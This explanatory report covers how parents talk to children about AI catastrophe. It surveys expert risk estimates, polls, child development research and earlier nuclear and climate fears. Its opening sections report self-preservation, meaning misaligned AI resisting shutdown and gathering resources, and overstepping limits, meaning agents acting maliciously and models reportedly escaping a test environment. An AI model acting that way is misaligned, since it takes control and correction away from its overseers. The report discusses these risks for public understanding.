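# How parents discuss the possibility of AI catastrophe with their children

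## Why has AI catastrophe become a subject for families?

AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Extinction is the worst case. For more than twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have argued, mostly among themselves, about whether this could happen. In September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience, and many parents had to decide what they thought of it and what, if anything, to tell their children. Some parents think the danger is real and near, while others find it far-fetched but have a child who has heard about it on a phone or in a classroom.

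### What the worry is

The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two groups of fears: that people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, and that they could lose control of it. The first is easy to picture and has a human culprit. AI might help somebody design a biological weapon or attack the computers that run power and water.

Loss of control takes more explaining because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its goals line by line, and the tendencies it develops may or may not match what they wanted. Researchers call a mismatch misalignment, and the work of preventing it alignment. A very capable misaligned system could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it stayed switched on and had more money and computers, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources even if it felt no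 hatred towards anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2003 with an imaginary AI that is given the task of making paperclips and eventually turns all the matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips.

The last step in the argument is that an AI that helps build a better AI could start a cycle too fast for people to understand or contain. The end product would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his statement.

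A newspaper reader can get most of this argument in seconds. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* (2026), a Chicago Sun-Times column, Steinberg put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini, which brought up the paperclips, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of resources. Gemini said a system would "neutralize" people who got in its way, but Steinberg wanted to know how. His complaint is fair, because the argument gives a reason why a system might remove humans but is vague about the means. People who accept the argument usually reply that we can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to name the moves. That reply is persuasive if one already believes that AI much more capable than humans is coming.

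Many experts doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it will happen soon. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded the company AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. Axios explains that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting attempts to turn it off. But these hurdles are less reassuring than they would have been a year earlier, because Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acting maliciously and beyond human understanding. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers will meet small failures first and fix them, which would make catastrophe unlikely, or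 whether the first serious failure will be one that nobody can undo.

### The numbers

People in the field often use the informal term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. The published estimates in Axios and its companion report on the extinction debate cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | doom |
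| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 25% (also given as 10–25%) | things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok | around 20% | doom |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction caused by AI |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | gives no figure | doom, which he thinks less likely than nuclear holocaust |

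The rows give probabilities for different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is the probability that everyone dies by a given date. Amodei's has no deadline and covers a broader class of very bad outcomes. Others cover the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which humans survive but no longer run their own affairs. None of these figures is based on measurement. Hinton, who has offered one himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

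Axios notes that when AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside the field hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing, which would stop anyone from boarding. Both interpretations are partly right, because the figure is a gut feeling, but it is the gut feeling of people who build AI. The difference matters more in families than among researchers, because a parent who repeats "ten per cent" to a twelve-year-old is passing on a guess that sounds like a statistic.

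### September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at the company, also supported the account.

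Little of this was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) lists at least four earlier departures or collective warnings since 2023, several from more senior people. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. But Coxon's audience was much larger. Jan Leike's resignation post at OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's at Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly a million in its first two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Axios soon put it above 110 million.

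The number of people who read Coxon's words is certainly smaller than the number of views, because one user can view a post many times. Still, the post prompted politicians to respond. Within about 48 hours, US Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister was asking for an international treaty.

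Lichtenberg thinks this post spread more widely than earlier ones because Americans were already receptive, having spent the year turning against data centres and the electricity bills they blamed on them. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep running into it, and then repeat it, so that others run into it too. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of the audience is no evidence either way about the danger, though this is hard to keep in mind during a week when every screen in the house is showing the same story.

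### What parents felt

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN on 28 September, begins with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, DC, who was scrolling through the warnings on her way home from the school run. She stopped walking a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old. Kinder used to be a researcher at Brookings, a Washington think tank, and left to start an organisation that studies what AI will do to jobs. But she told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," and she cleared her schedule.

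Hubinger's estimate probably affects parents partly because it comes with a deadline. Ten years is more concrete to the mother of a four-year-old than to a policy analyst, because she knows her child will be fourteen by then.

Kinder is only one parent, and reporters choose vivid examples to open their stories. Other scattered reports describe similar worry. Steinberg mentions one neighbour in Northbrook, a suburb of Chicago, who confided how worried she was, and another who was storing freeze-dried food. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that AI fears had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects her account and similar ones. These accounts come from adults talking about themselves, and therapists see people who are already distressed.

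The change from a year earlier is noticeable. The Star's *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI* (2025) quotes Adam Tal, an Israeli father of two boys, who was "very worried" about deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings), about no longer being able to tell what is real, and about threats he hadn't been trained to spot. These are serious worries, but they are about the world his sons would grow up in, while the CNN headline is about whether children will grow up at all.

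Some doubted that the new mood was good for children. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an opinion piece for TIME, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) warned that people could become so absorbed in what might go wrong that they miss what is starting to go right.

### How many people are afraid

Polls suggest that other people shared Kinder's concern, though how many depends on the wording. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. That figure combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with people who are "very" concerned, so it includes a good deal of mild unease. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about extinction.

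Two news reports from 16 September describe Americans' concern about AI differently, though both may well rest on the same survey. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes respondents as afraid, while Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see a moderate risk. A parent can see a moderate risk without being afraid. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, Americans also favored a moderate response, wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

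All of these are polls of adults. The surveys that come closest to children cover young people's general concern about AI and its effect on jobs, rather than catastrophe. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported for the Pew Research Center that concern was rising among the young and that jobs were a large part of it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 55% of people aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the first time the figure for this age group had passed half. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 61% to 73% in two years. In the survey behind TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (2026), nearly half of the young respondents expected AI to damage their careers.

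Such figures don't prove that young people are terrified of extinction. A 19-year-old who fears that there will be no entry-level work still expects people to have employers. The figures also leave out everyone under 18, so they can't show how many ten-year-olds have heard that AI might kill everyone, or how many of them lie awake over it.

### How the subject reaches a child

In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, an opinion piece for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Bernard and McNall (2026) argue that the warnings spread from the technology industry into homes, phones and classrooms. They say a ten-year-old lacks the context to tell a dispute within the AI industry from the end of the world. That seems plausible, but they offer no figures for it. McNall also founded a company that provides character-education programmes to schools, the kind of help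 the article recommends.

Children can hear about AI catastrophe in several ways. A child could have seen CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) on television at home in late September, and the segment's title is close to the question a child would ask. Film is another route, and Daniel Roher made the documentary *The AI Doc* as a father-to-be. A child can also ask a chatbot while alone, and it will answer as readily as it answered Steinberg. Classmates and overheard adults are probably important too, given how many adults were talking about the subject that month, though this is an inference from common sense.

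Children can also become interested in extinction without hearing about AI, which is then one more possible cause for them to think about. Julia Wise, a mother who writes within the AI safety community (the researchers, writers and campaigners who work on preventing AI catastrophe), says in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that one of her daughters became interested in extinction through dinosaurs and used to check the window for asteroids.

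Parents looking for guidance on discussing AI with their children will find plenty, but most of it isn't about catastrophe. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) is typical. It sensibly suggests asking children how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how using them feels, but a child who has asked whether everyone is going to die needs a different conversation.

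### What there is to go on

Little material deals directly with families and AI catastrophe. It consists of news interviews, opinion pieces, a few essays by parents in the AI safety community, and advice from psychologists, some of whom have begun to apply what they know about other fears to this one. The polls cover adults, and none of the material follows children over time or compares children whose parents told them about the risk with those whose parents did not.

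The better studies are about nuclear war, climate change, frightening news, death in the family, and how anxious parents make their children anxious. They are useful here because a seven-year-old's understanding of death doesn't depend on the threat. But their findings only partly apply to AI. Parents in the Cold War disagreed about whether nuclear weapons would ever be used, though nobody disputed what one would do to a city. With AI, experts disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe at all, and parents have to explain that disagreement too.

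## What can a child understand about extinction at different ages?

To understand the claim that AI might kill everyone within ten years, a child has to know that death is permanent and comes to everybody, and that a whole species can end. The child also has to grasp how large the chance is, how long ten years is, what an AI is and whether it can want anything. Children acquire these ideas at different ages, so a five-year-old can repeat the claim word for word and mean something very different from what a parent hears. Psychologists have mostly studied these ideas one at a time, with questions about things like dead animals and coloured marbles, so it is harder to know how a child combines them.

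### Death

Psychologists once thought, following Jean Piaget, that children understood death poorly until they were nine or ten. They revised this view when they began asking children about separate parts of the concept. Speece and Brent (1984), in *Children's understanding of death*, reviewed the research on three parts: irreversibility (a dead person cannot come back), nonfunctionality (a dead body doesn't eat, breathe or feel) and universality (every living thing dies). They concluded that most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand all three between the ages of five and seven. Later researchers often add causality, the knowledge that people die because their bodies break down, which children usually understand last.

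Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren (2020) note in *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death* that many parents report their children start asking about death at around three. Barrett and Behne (2005) compared German children with children of the Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Amazon. By the age of four, both groups understood that a dead animal or person can no longer act, and could tell death from sleep.

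For *Children's and adults' understanding of death* (2018), Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 93 children aged 4 to 11 in the East of England, and 43 adults. They asked, for example, whether a dead person can ever come back to life, needs food, can move around or has dreams. The table gives the share of each age group whose answers were purely biological.

| What the questions tested | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–9 | Ages 10–11 | Adults |
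|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people die | 53% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| All living things die | 42% | 64% | 86% | 93% |
| Death is permanent | 68% | 74% | 47% | 96% |
| Body and mind stop working | 68% | 60% | 38% | 100% |
| Why bodies die | 5% | 30% | 52% | 100% |

The drop at ten and eleven probably doesn't mean that the older children had forgotten anything. When asked whether death is permanent, 29% of them combined biology with religious or spiritual ideas, and across the whole interview this mixing was more common among older children whose parents were religious or believed in an afterlife. The 5% in the bottom row excludes any child who named an illness or an accident but didn't explain what it did to the body, because Panagiotaki and colleagues did not count such answers as biological. A five-year-old who knows that people can die in a car crash already knows enough about causes to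 follow the claim that AI could kill people. The groups were small, with 19 children in the youngest and 21 in the oldest, so one child shifts a figure by about five points.

Many children had trouble with the idea that the mind stops at death. Thirty-one gave answers about body and mind that were neither biological nor religious, and 29 of them thought a dead person can dream. To a child who believes this, being dead may seem more like a very long absence than like nothing.

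Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, interviewed 114 children aged five and six at a Chinese kindergarten, using the story of *The Lion King* to put them at ease. They found that children learn the components of the concept of death in a certain order and unevenly. Children whose families talked openly about death had a better grasp of its causes but a weaker grasp of its universality, so talking doesn't seem to help with every component.

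Learning about death doesn't seem to make children more afraid of it. Menendez and colleagues cite research in which children who better understood the biology of death were less anxious about it. But lower anxiety could be the cause of the better understanding, since they also cite clinical work suggesting that fear makes it harder for bereaved children to reason about death.

### The end of a whole species

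A child can know that every person dies and still assume that there will always be people, because new ones keep being born. Some of the closest evidence comes from a study by the psychologist Evans, in which 99 children of preschool and early school age looked at pictures of North American mammals and simple manufactured objects and said whether such things had always existed. Only the eight- and nine-year-olds consistently accepted that they had not. Some of the five- to seven-year-olds seemed to think that the animals had always been around, perhaps underground. The question was about how animals began rather than how they end, but a child who thinks bears have always existed will probably struggle to understand their extinction as well.

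Many four-year-olds know that dinosaurs died out, but some may understand extinction only as a fact about dinosaurs. Parenting Science's *Dinosaurs for kids* cites research by Kathy Johnson and colleagues, who found that young dinosaur experts know a lot about particular dinosaurs without connecting it to biology in general. Children may also not think of people as animals. When Evans and colleagues asked 6- to 12-year-olds which things were animals, the children were clear about everything except humans.

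By their mid-teens, children can understand extinction in detail and feel sad about it. In *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, a 14-year-old girl from the Galápagos Islands explains that when the climate changes, iguanas have to go deeper for algae and sea lion pups die waiting for their mothers. A 16-year-old imagines the island without its animals and says there would be "too much silence". These teenagers live among famous and threatened wildlife, so they have probably thought about extinction more than most people their age.

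### What counts as possible

Young children often deny that unusual but possible events can happen. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly two decades of experiments showing this. In an early one, Shtulman and Carey asked children whether people could do ordinary things such as eating an apple, strange things such as keeping a zebra as a pet, and impossible things such as walking through a brick wall. The children agreed with adults about the apple and the wall. But most four- to six-year-olds said that nobody could have a pet zebra, and even eight-year-olds accepted the strange events much less often than adults did. Other researchers have since found the same pattern many times, including in China and Iran.

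A five-year-old who says robots can't kill everybody may simply think it's impossible, rather than be hiding fear.

Hearing about a similar event can make an unlikely one easier for children to believe. They were more willing to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about somebody with a pet elephant, and more willing still to accept strange events when they also heard how those events could happen. The extinction of the dinosaurs is a precedent for death by asteroid. A film about murderous robots might be one for AI, though that is a guess. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that her children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through, which fits the idea that children judge what could happen by what has already happened.

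### "10% within ten years"

Young children are better at recognizing that an unlikely event is possible when they can see all the possible outcomes. Goulding and colleagues describe a task in which children see a bag holding ten blue marbles and one red one. They generally understand that someone who pulls out a marble without looking could get the red one. The probability is one in eleven, or about 9%, close to the 10% figure often cited in arguments about AI. But children can't see all the possible outcomes of AI, and a catastrophe is the sort of strange event that young children rule out.

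Knowing that an outcome is possible is different from knowing how likely it is. *The Development of Diagnostic Reasoning about Uncertain Events between Ages 4–7* describes experiments in which 4- to 10-year-olds saw a spinner with black and white areas and predicted where the pointer would land. Children under six picked colours at random, regardless of the size of each area, while older children showed an early understanding of probability.

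Other experiments have had more mixed results. According to *Children's Neglect of Probabilities in Decision Making with and without Feedback*, five-year-olds can consider both the prize and the odds when judging how good a gamble is, but six-year-olds failed to use stated odds systematically when choosing between options. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* points out that it is also unclear whether young children think in proportions at all, so they may not understand percentages.

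To a five-year-old, "10%" is probably just a number. "Ten years" is hardly easier to grasp, because it is twice as long as the child has been alive, and the child can barely imagine being 15. Children also seem to be less strict about what can happen in the future. Goulding and colleagues cite work by Khan and Starmans (2026) in which five- to eight-year-olds thought impossible things, such as flying or owning a unicorn, were more possible in the future than in the past.

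A nine-year-old can work out that she will be nineteen in ten years, and she may have some ability to reason about probabilities. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* cites an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which children chose between options with stated outcomes and probabilities. Children aged five to seven didn't systematically take the differences in value into account, but those aged eight to eleven began to approach adult performance. The experiment was a game with known odds and small stakes, however, and a nine-year-old who can tell a good bet from a bad one may still hear "a 10% chance that everyone dies" as "everyone might die" and ignore the number.

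The arithmetic should no longer be the main obstacle for a fourteen-year-old who has studied probability at school. The same article cites Fischbein and Gazit's teaching programme for children aged 10 to 13, in which the ability to understand and calculate simple and combined probabilities rose sharply with age. But a teenager may still mistake a p(doom) for a measured frequency, as many adults do.

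### Does an AI want things?

Children often think machines have some kind of mind. In *The Minds of Machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot called Nao. The children thought each machine shared some features with living agents, such as thoughts or experiences, but older children thought this less than younger ones.

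Older children can still believe that a machine has a mind when it behaves like a person. In an experiment that Peter Kahn and colleagues published in 2012, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 played with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in a game and put it in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings, although the 15-year-olds were less inclined to think so. Robovie and Alexa could do far less than a current chatbot. Children who talk to chatbots every day may be even more inclined to think they have minds, or they may have become more skeptical.

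A child can believe that a machine has a mind without finding it frightening. In *Creepiness Creeps In* (2019), Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 either a machine-like robot or a very human-like one. Only those older than nine found the human-like robot creepier.

How a child imagines a dangerous AI will depend partly on how well the child understands intentions. Evans describes how children explain why somebody knocked over a glass. Preschoolers often say that he wanted to, and children don't fully describe the knowledge and plans behind the act until they are about eight or nine. A young child who hears that AI is dangerous will therefore probably picture an angry robot that wants to hurt people. To understand the worry about misalignment, a child has to see how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to an outcome that nobody wanted.

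Evans found that children start to combine immediate and remote causes at around the same age, but still have difficulty understanding processes that have no purpose. She asked children how an invented land animal, the "spiggle", might change after a flood covered its island. One younger child thought that a spiggle had learned to swim by copying the fish and then taught the others. A ten-year-old with no schooling in evolution worked out that the spiggles with webbed feet would survive, until eventually all spiggles had webbed feet. Her answer was unusual, as many students and adults still explain evolution in terms of purposes. They may find it just as hard to imagine an AI that does harm without malice.

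### What frightens children, and one girl at a window

Normal fears also change with age. Babies and toddlers fear strangers and separation from their parents. Preschoolers come to fear the dark, animals and monsters too, and schoolchildren begin to fear injury, death and disasters. Teenagers worry more about what others think of them and about the future, including the world's. These stages overlap a good deal. Peter Muris and colleagues (2000) interviewed 190 children aged 4 to 12 and found that fears and scary dreams were already common at four to six, peaked at seven to nine and then declined. Worry was clearly more common from seven onwards, which makes sense if worrying requires a child to imagine a chain of future events.

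However, young children can fear things they don't believe could ordinarily happen. Goulding and colleagues note that young children worry about monsters in closets and alligators under beds, though children of about the same age say an alligator under the bed would take magic. Young children can also blame themselves for bad events. CNM's *Developmental perspectives on death*, a college textbook page, explains that children aged four to seven may think somebody's death is their own fault because they believe their thoughts have power. Those aged seven to ten may imagine death as a human figure who carried the person away. A child who does this might easily imagine AI as such a figure.

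Julia Wise's daughter was about four when she began checking the window for asteroids. She didn't seem disturbed in the way an adult doing the same thing would be, and may have felt more like someone looking out for a bus. She knew of a precedent for an asteroid strike, but she probably had little idea of how unlikely one was or what the end of humanity would involve. Wise suspects that young children mind their own death and separation from the people they love more than they mind everyone else dying too. She thinks there might even be some comfort in everyone going together.

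The mother's interpretation is plausible, but it covers only one girl and rests on what she said and did. Another four-year-old who had learned how the dinosaurs died might have refused to sleep alone, and repeated checking can be a sign of anxiety. The same girl might also have reacted differently at nine. Asteroids are a limited guide to AI because they have no intentions and a child can look out of the window and see that none is there, whereas AI is already in the house and can talk.

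The ages in the table below are rough averages, and children of the same age differ widely.

| Age | Death and extinction | Chance and time | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | Knows that the dead can't act, and often that death is permanent; may know that dinosaurs died out without applying this to people | Can see that a rare outcome is possible if it is in plain view, but not how likely it is; ten years is too long to picture | May believe that machines think and feel; likely to imagine danger as a robot that wants to hurt people |
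| 6 to 9 | Usually knows that everyone dies; from about 8, accepts that a kind of animal has not always existed | From about 8, begins to use stated odds in simple choices; can work out an age ten years ahead | Still tends to see minds in machines; from about 8, understands the plans behind an action |
| 10 to 12 | Knows that death is inevitable, often alongside beliefs about an afterlife; better able to think of a whole species ending | Can learn to calculate simple probabilities | Can begin to follow how harm might come about without malice |
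| 13 and over | Can understand extinction as a permanent loss and explain how it might happen | Can understand what 10% means, and that an expert's guess is not a measurement | Less inclined to see feelings in machines; can follow the argument about misalignment and the objections to it |

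## What did nuclear war and climate change teach about children's fear of catastrophe?

Psychologists have studied children's fear of a worldwide catastrophe on a large scale twice before, first with nuclear war and later with climate change. They have questioned well over a hundred thousand young people, most of them teenagers, and there is little doubt that many were worried. Researchers have found it much harder to learn whether the worry harmed them, or whether parents helped by talking about it.

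### Asking children about the bomb

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, the psychologists Milton Schwebel and Sibylle Escalona separately surveyed children aged 10 to 18. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), both found that children feared nuclear war and that many expected it to happen.

In *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, Escalona (1964) described a pilot study of 311 children aged 10 to 17 from the New York area. She didn't want to prompt them to think about war, so her questions never mentioned it. She asked the children to imagine the world in about ten years, say how they would like it to be different, and make three wishes. The children wrote about moon trips, flying cars, robots and having lots of money. But 218 of them (70%) also brought up war or peace, including a 12-year-old who wrote, "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world."

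The 70% includes children who hoped for peace as well as those who expected war, and some of them answered in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Escalona warned that her sample couldn't support general conclusions even about New York, but she was convinced that the nuclear threat had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on children's development. She argued that teenagers come to terms with the adult world because it offers them something to look forward to, which it can't do if they may have no future. This is plausible, but she asked children what they expected and didn't measure their development.

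Few researchers returned to the subject until the late 1970s, when the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 high-school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student answered, "the world's final demise". All the questions were about nuclear matters, so the students knew what interested the researchers and may have answered accordingly. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) conceded this, and also that the sampling was unsystematic and that the questionnaire didn't compare nuclear war with other worries. The Crimson complained that psychiatrists who wanted disarmament were using children's fear to argue for it.

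Other researchers corrected some of these faults by drawing better samples or by hiding the nuclear question among other questions. The table compares Escalona's study with five that Beardslee reviewed.

| Place and time | Young people | How war came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York area, 1962–63 | 311, aged 10–17 | Open questions about the world in ten years | 70% mentioned war or peace |
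| Finland, early 1980s | 6,851, aged 12–18 | Open question about their three main fears, in a health survey | 81% named war |
| Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000, grades 9–13 | Open question about their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| Chicago area, 1983–84 | 356, grade 11 | General question about problems facing the world | About 20% named nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| California, 1983 | 913, aged 11–19 | List of 20 worries to rate | 58% worried or very worried about nuclear war |
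| United States, 1982 | At least 16,000 in their last year of high school | List of national problems, with a question on how often they worried about each | 31% of boys often worried about nuclear war |

The Finnish and Canadian teenagers named war themselves, so leading questions can't account for all of this. But how the question is asked evidently matters a great deal, since one general question about the world's problems produced 20% and another about personal fears produced 81%. Many teenagers who name a fear also seem to spend little time worrying about it. In Toronto, 63% called nuclear war a very important worry, but 8% felt fear or anxiety about it almost every day. In both Toronto and California, the death of a parent ranked above nuclear war.

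The last row of the table comes from a team led by Jerald Bachman, which asked a new group of American high school seniors the same questions every spring. In 1976, 7% of the boys said they often worried about nuclear war. By 1982 it was 31%, and the girls' answers changed similarly. The question stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the rise. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* blamed the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted to halt the arms race, for scaring children with graphic propaganda. The timing fits, but a yearly survey can't separate the movement's influence from that of the growing tension between the superpowers and the increase in television dramas about nuclear war in the same years.

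Even in 1982, only about 36% of high school seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be everyone's fate within their lifetime, while a majority agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

### Were only some children afraid?

The psychiatrist Robert Coles thought his colleagues were generalising from an unusual group of children. He said he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. He concluded that deep fear of the bomb was largely confined to the children of upper-class parents active in the antinuclear movement. According to the Crimson, Black children he knew in Boston's Roxbury neighbourhood talked to him about drugs, drink and a future with no work. He also complained that reporters and social scientists interviewed children the morning after a television drama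 about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened.

Beardslee objected that Coles hadn't explained how he chose the children or which interviews he reported. The big surveys also count against Coles. In Bachman's 1982 data, high-school seniors who didn't plan on college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of Black seniors thought annihilation was probably coming in their lifetime, compared with 34% of white seniors. In *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, answers were similar across economic backgrounds.

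Escalona's figures may help to reconcile the two sides. Excluding an unusually pessimistic group from Harlem, only 39% of the children from poor neighbourhoods in her study mentioned war, while every child in the upper-middle-class group did. But the poor children who mentioned it were at least as pessimistic as the others. Escalona thought that poverty, school grades and gangs left poor children less room to worry about remote dangers. If so, Coles could have been right about what was usually on these children's minds but wrong about what they would say if asked about nuclear war.

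A survey that sorts teenagers by race or college plans can't test his separate claim about activist parents, because most well-off parents weren't activists.

### When parents talked about the bomb

John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor, who ran the Californian survey, came closest to finding out whether talking with parents made a difference. Of their 913 students, 51% had never spoken to their parents about nuclear war, and another 39% had done so only a few times. The most worried students had talked with their parents more often than the others, scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented. A second group of 250 Californian teenagers showed the same pattern.

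This is encouraging for parents who want to be open, but it doesn't show that openness helped. Confident teenagers with attentive parents may find it easier to start such a conversation. The conversations may even have increased the worry, and these teenagers may have done well because of other things about their families.

Other studies compared parents' feelings with their children's. *Nuclear fear and children*, a Kent State University thesis, found that 10-year-olds paid attention to nuclear issues when their parents did. The more the parents worried about nuclear war, the more hopeless the children were about the arms race. But children were more afraid of not surviving a war when their parents worried less about survival, so they didn't simply share their parents' worries. *Nuclear family* (Hamilton, Knox and Keilin, 1986) compared 317 college students with their parents and found almost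 no relationship between their reactions to the nuclear threat. Parents and students were also poor at guessing each other's attitudes, perhaps because they rarely discussed the subject.

Soviet families seem to have discussed nuclear war more than American ones. In 1983 Eric Chivian and colleagues gave questionnaires to 293 children at two Soviet summer camps. Almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, yet 75% were optimistic about preventing one, compared with 25% of American students. Family conversations may not explain this difference, because nearly all of the Soviet children had also taken part in official peace education. The children were also not typical, since one of the camps was for those selected as outstanding.

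None of these researchers studied the same children before and after a conversation. The review *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War* notes that few others studied families at all.

### Did the fear do lasting harm?

Researchers had not shown that the nuclear threat harmed children, but some people were sure that it did. The California Legislature wrote into law that children's "frequent lack of motivation" was substantially influenced by the fear that they had no future. Beardslee, who was himself deeply concerned about the effects on children, acknowledged in 1986 that no study had demonstrated that the threat caused serious psychological illness, and that nobody had attempted a large study of the question.

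Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004). In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, they asked students at ten Finnish high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. The students' average age was just under 17. Nearly five years later, the researchers gave 626 of them a questionnaire that screens for problems such as anxiety and depression. Of those who had never feared nuclear war in that month, 24% now scored high enough to suggest a common mental disorder, compared with 42% of those who had feared it at least once a week.

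After Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for other risk factors, such as an anxious temperament, the weekly group still had about twice the odds of a high score. Students who had felt the fear less than once a week didn't differ reliably from those who hadn't felt it, so the study gives no sign that occasional fear does lasting damage.

It is harder to say whether frequent fear does damage. The fear came first, as one would expect if it were a cause, but the researchers didn't give the students the same mental health questionnaire at the start. They excluded students who had already used mental health services, which would have left in anyone who was unwell and hadn't sought help. A questionnaire about anxious temperament also captures only part of what makes a person vulnerable. Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether the fear contributed to later illness or was an early sign of it.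 Either way, a parent of a teenager who is afraid every week has reason to pay attention.

"Fear of nuclear war" covers more than one state of mind. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* used Bachman's yearly survey to measure concern and despair separately and found, unexpectedly, that the two were barely related. Concerned students tended to be interested in government and to believe they could influence it, while despairing students tended to have low self-esteem, feel alienated from politics and show signs of poor mental health. The data can't show whether despair about the bomb made students unwell or whether students who were already unhappy also despaired about the bomb. But asking teenagers how often they feel afraid may not distinguish those who worry about nuclear war and still expect to have a say in the future from those who have given up.

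### Climate change

The best-known climate survey has some of the same weaknesses as the early nuclear ones, though it is far larger. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. *Hope and Fear* (2026), a study of older teenagers in California, cites the survey's main results: 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% said the future was frightening, 39% hesitated to have children because of climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives.

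More than half also agreed that "humanity is doomed". *Planetary health and mental health* shows that answers varied widely by country. In India and the Philippines, 74% reported effects on daily life, compared with 26% in the United States and 28% in Britain.

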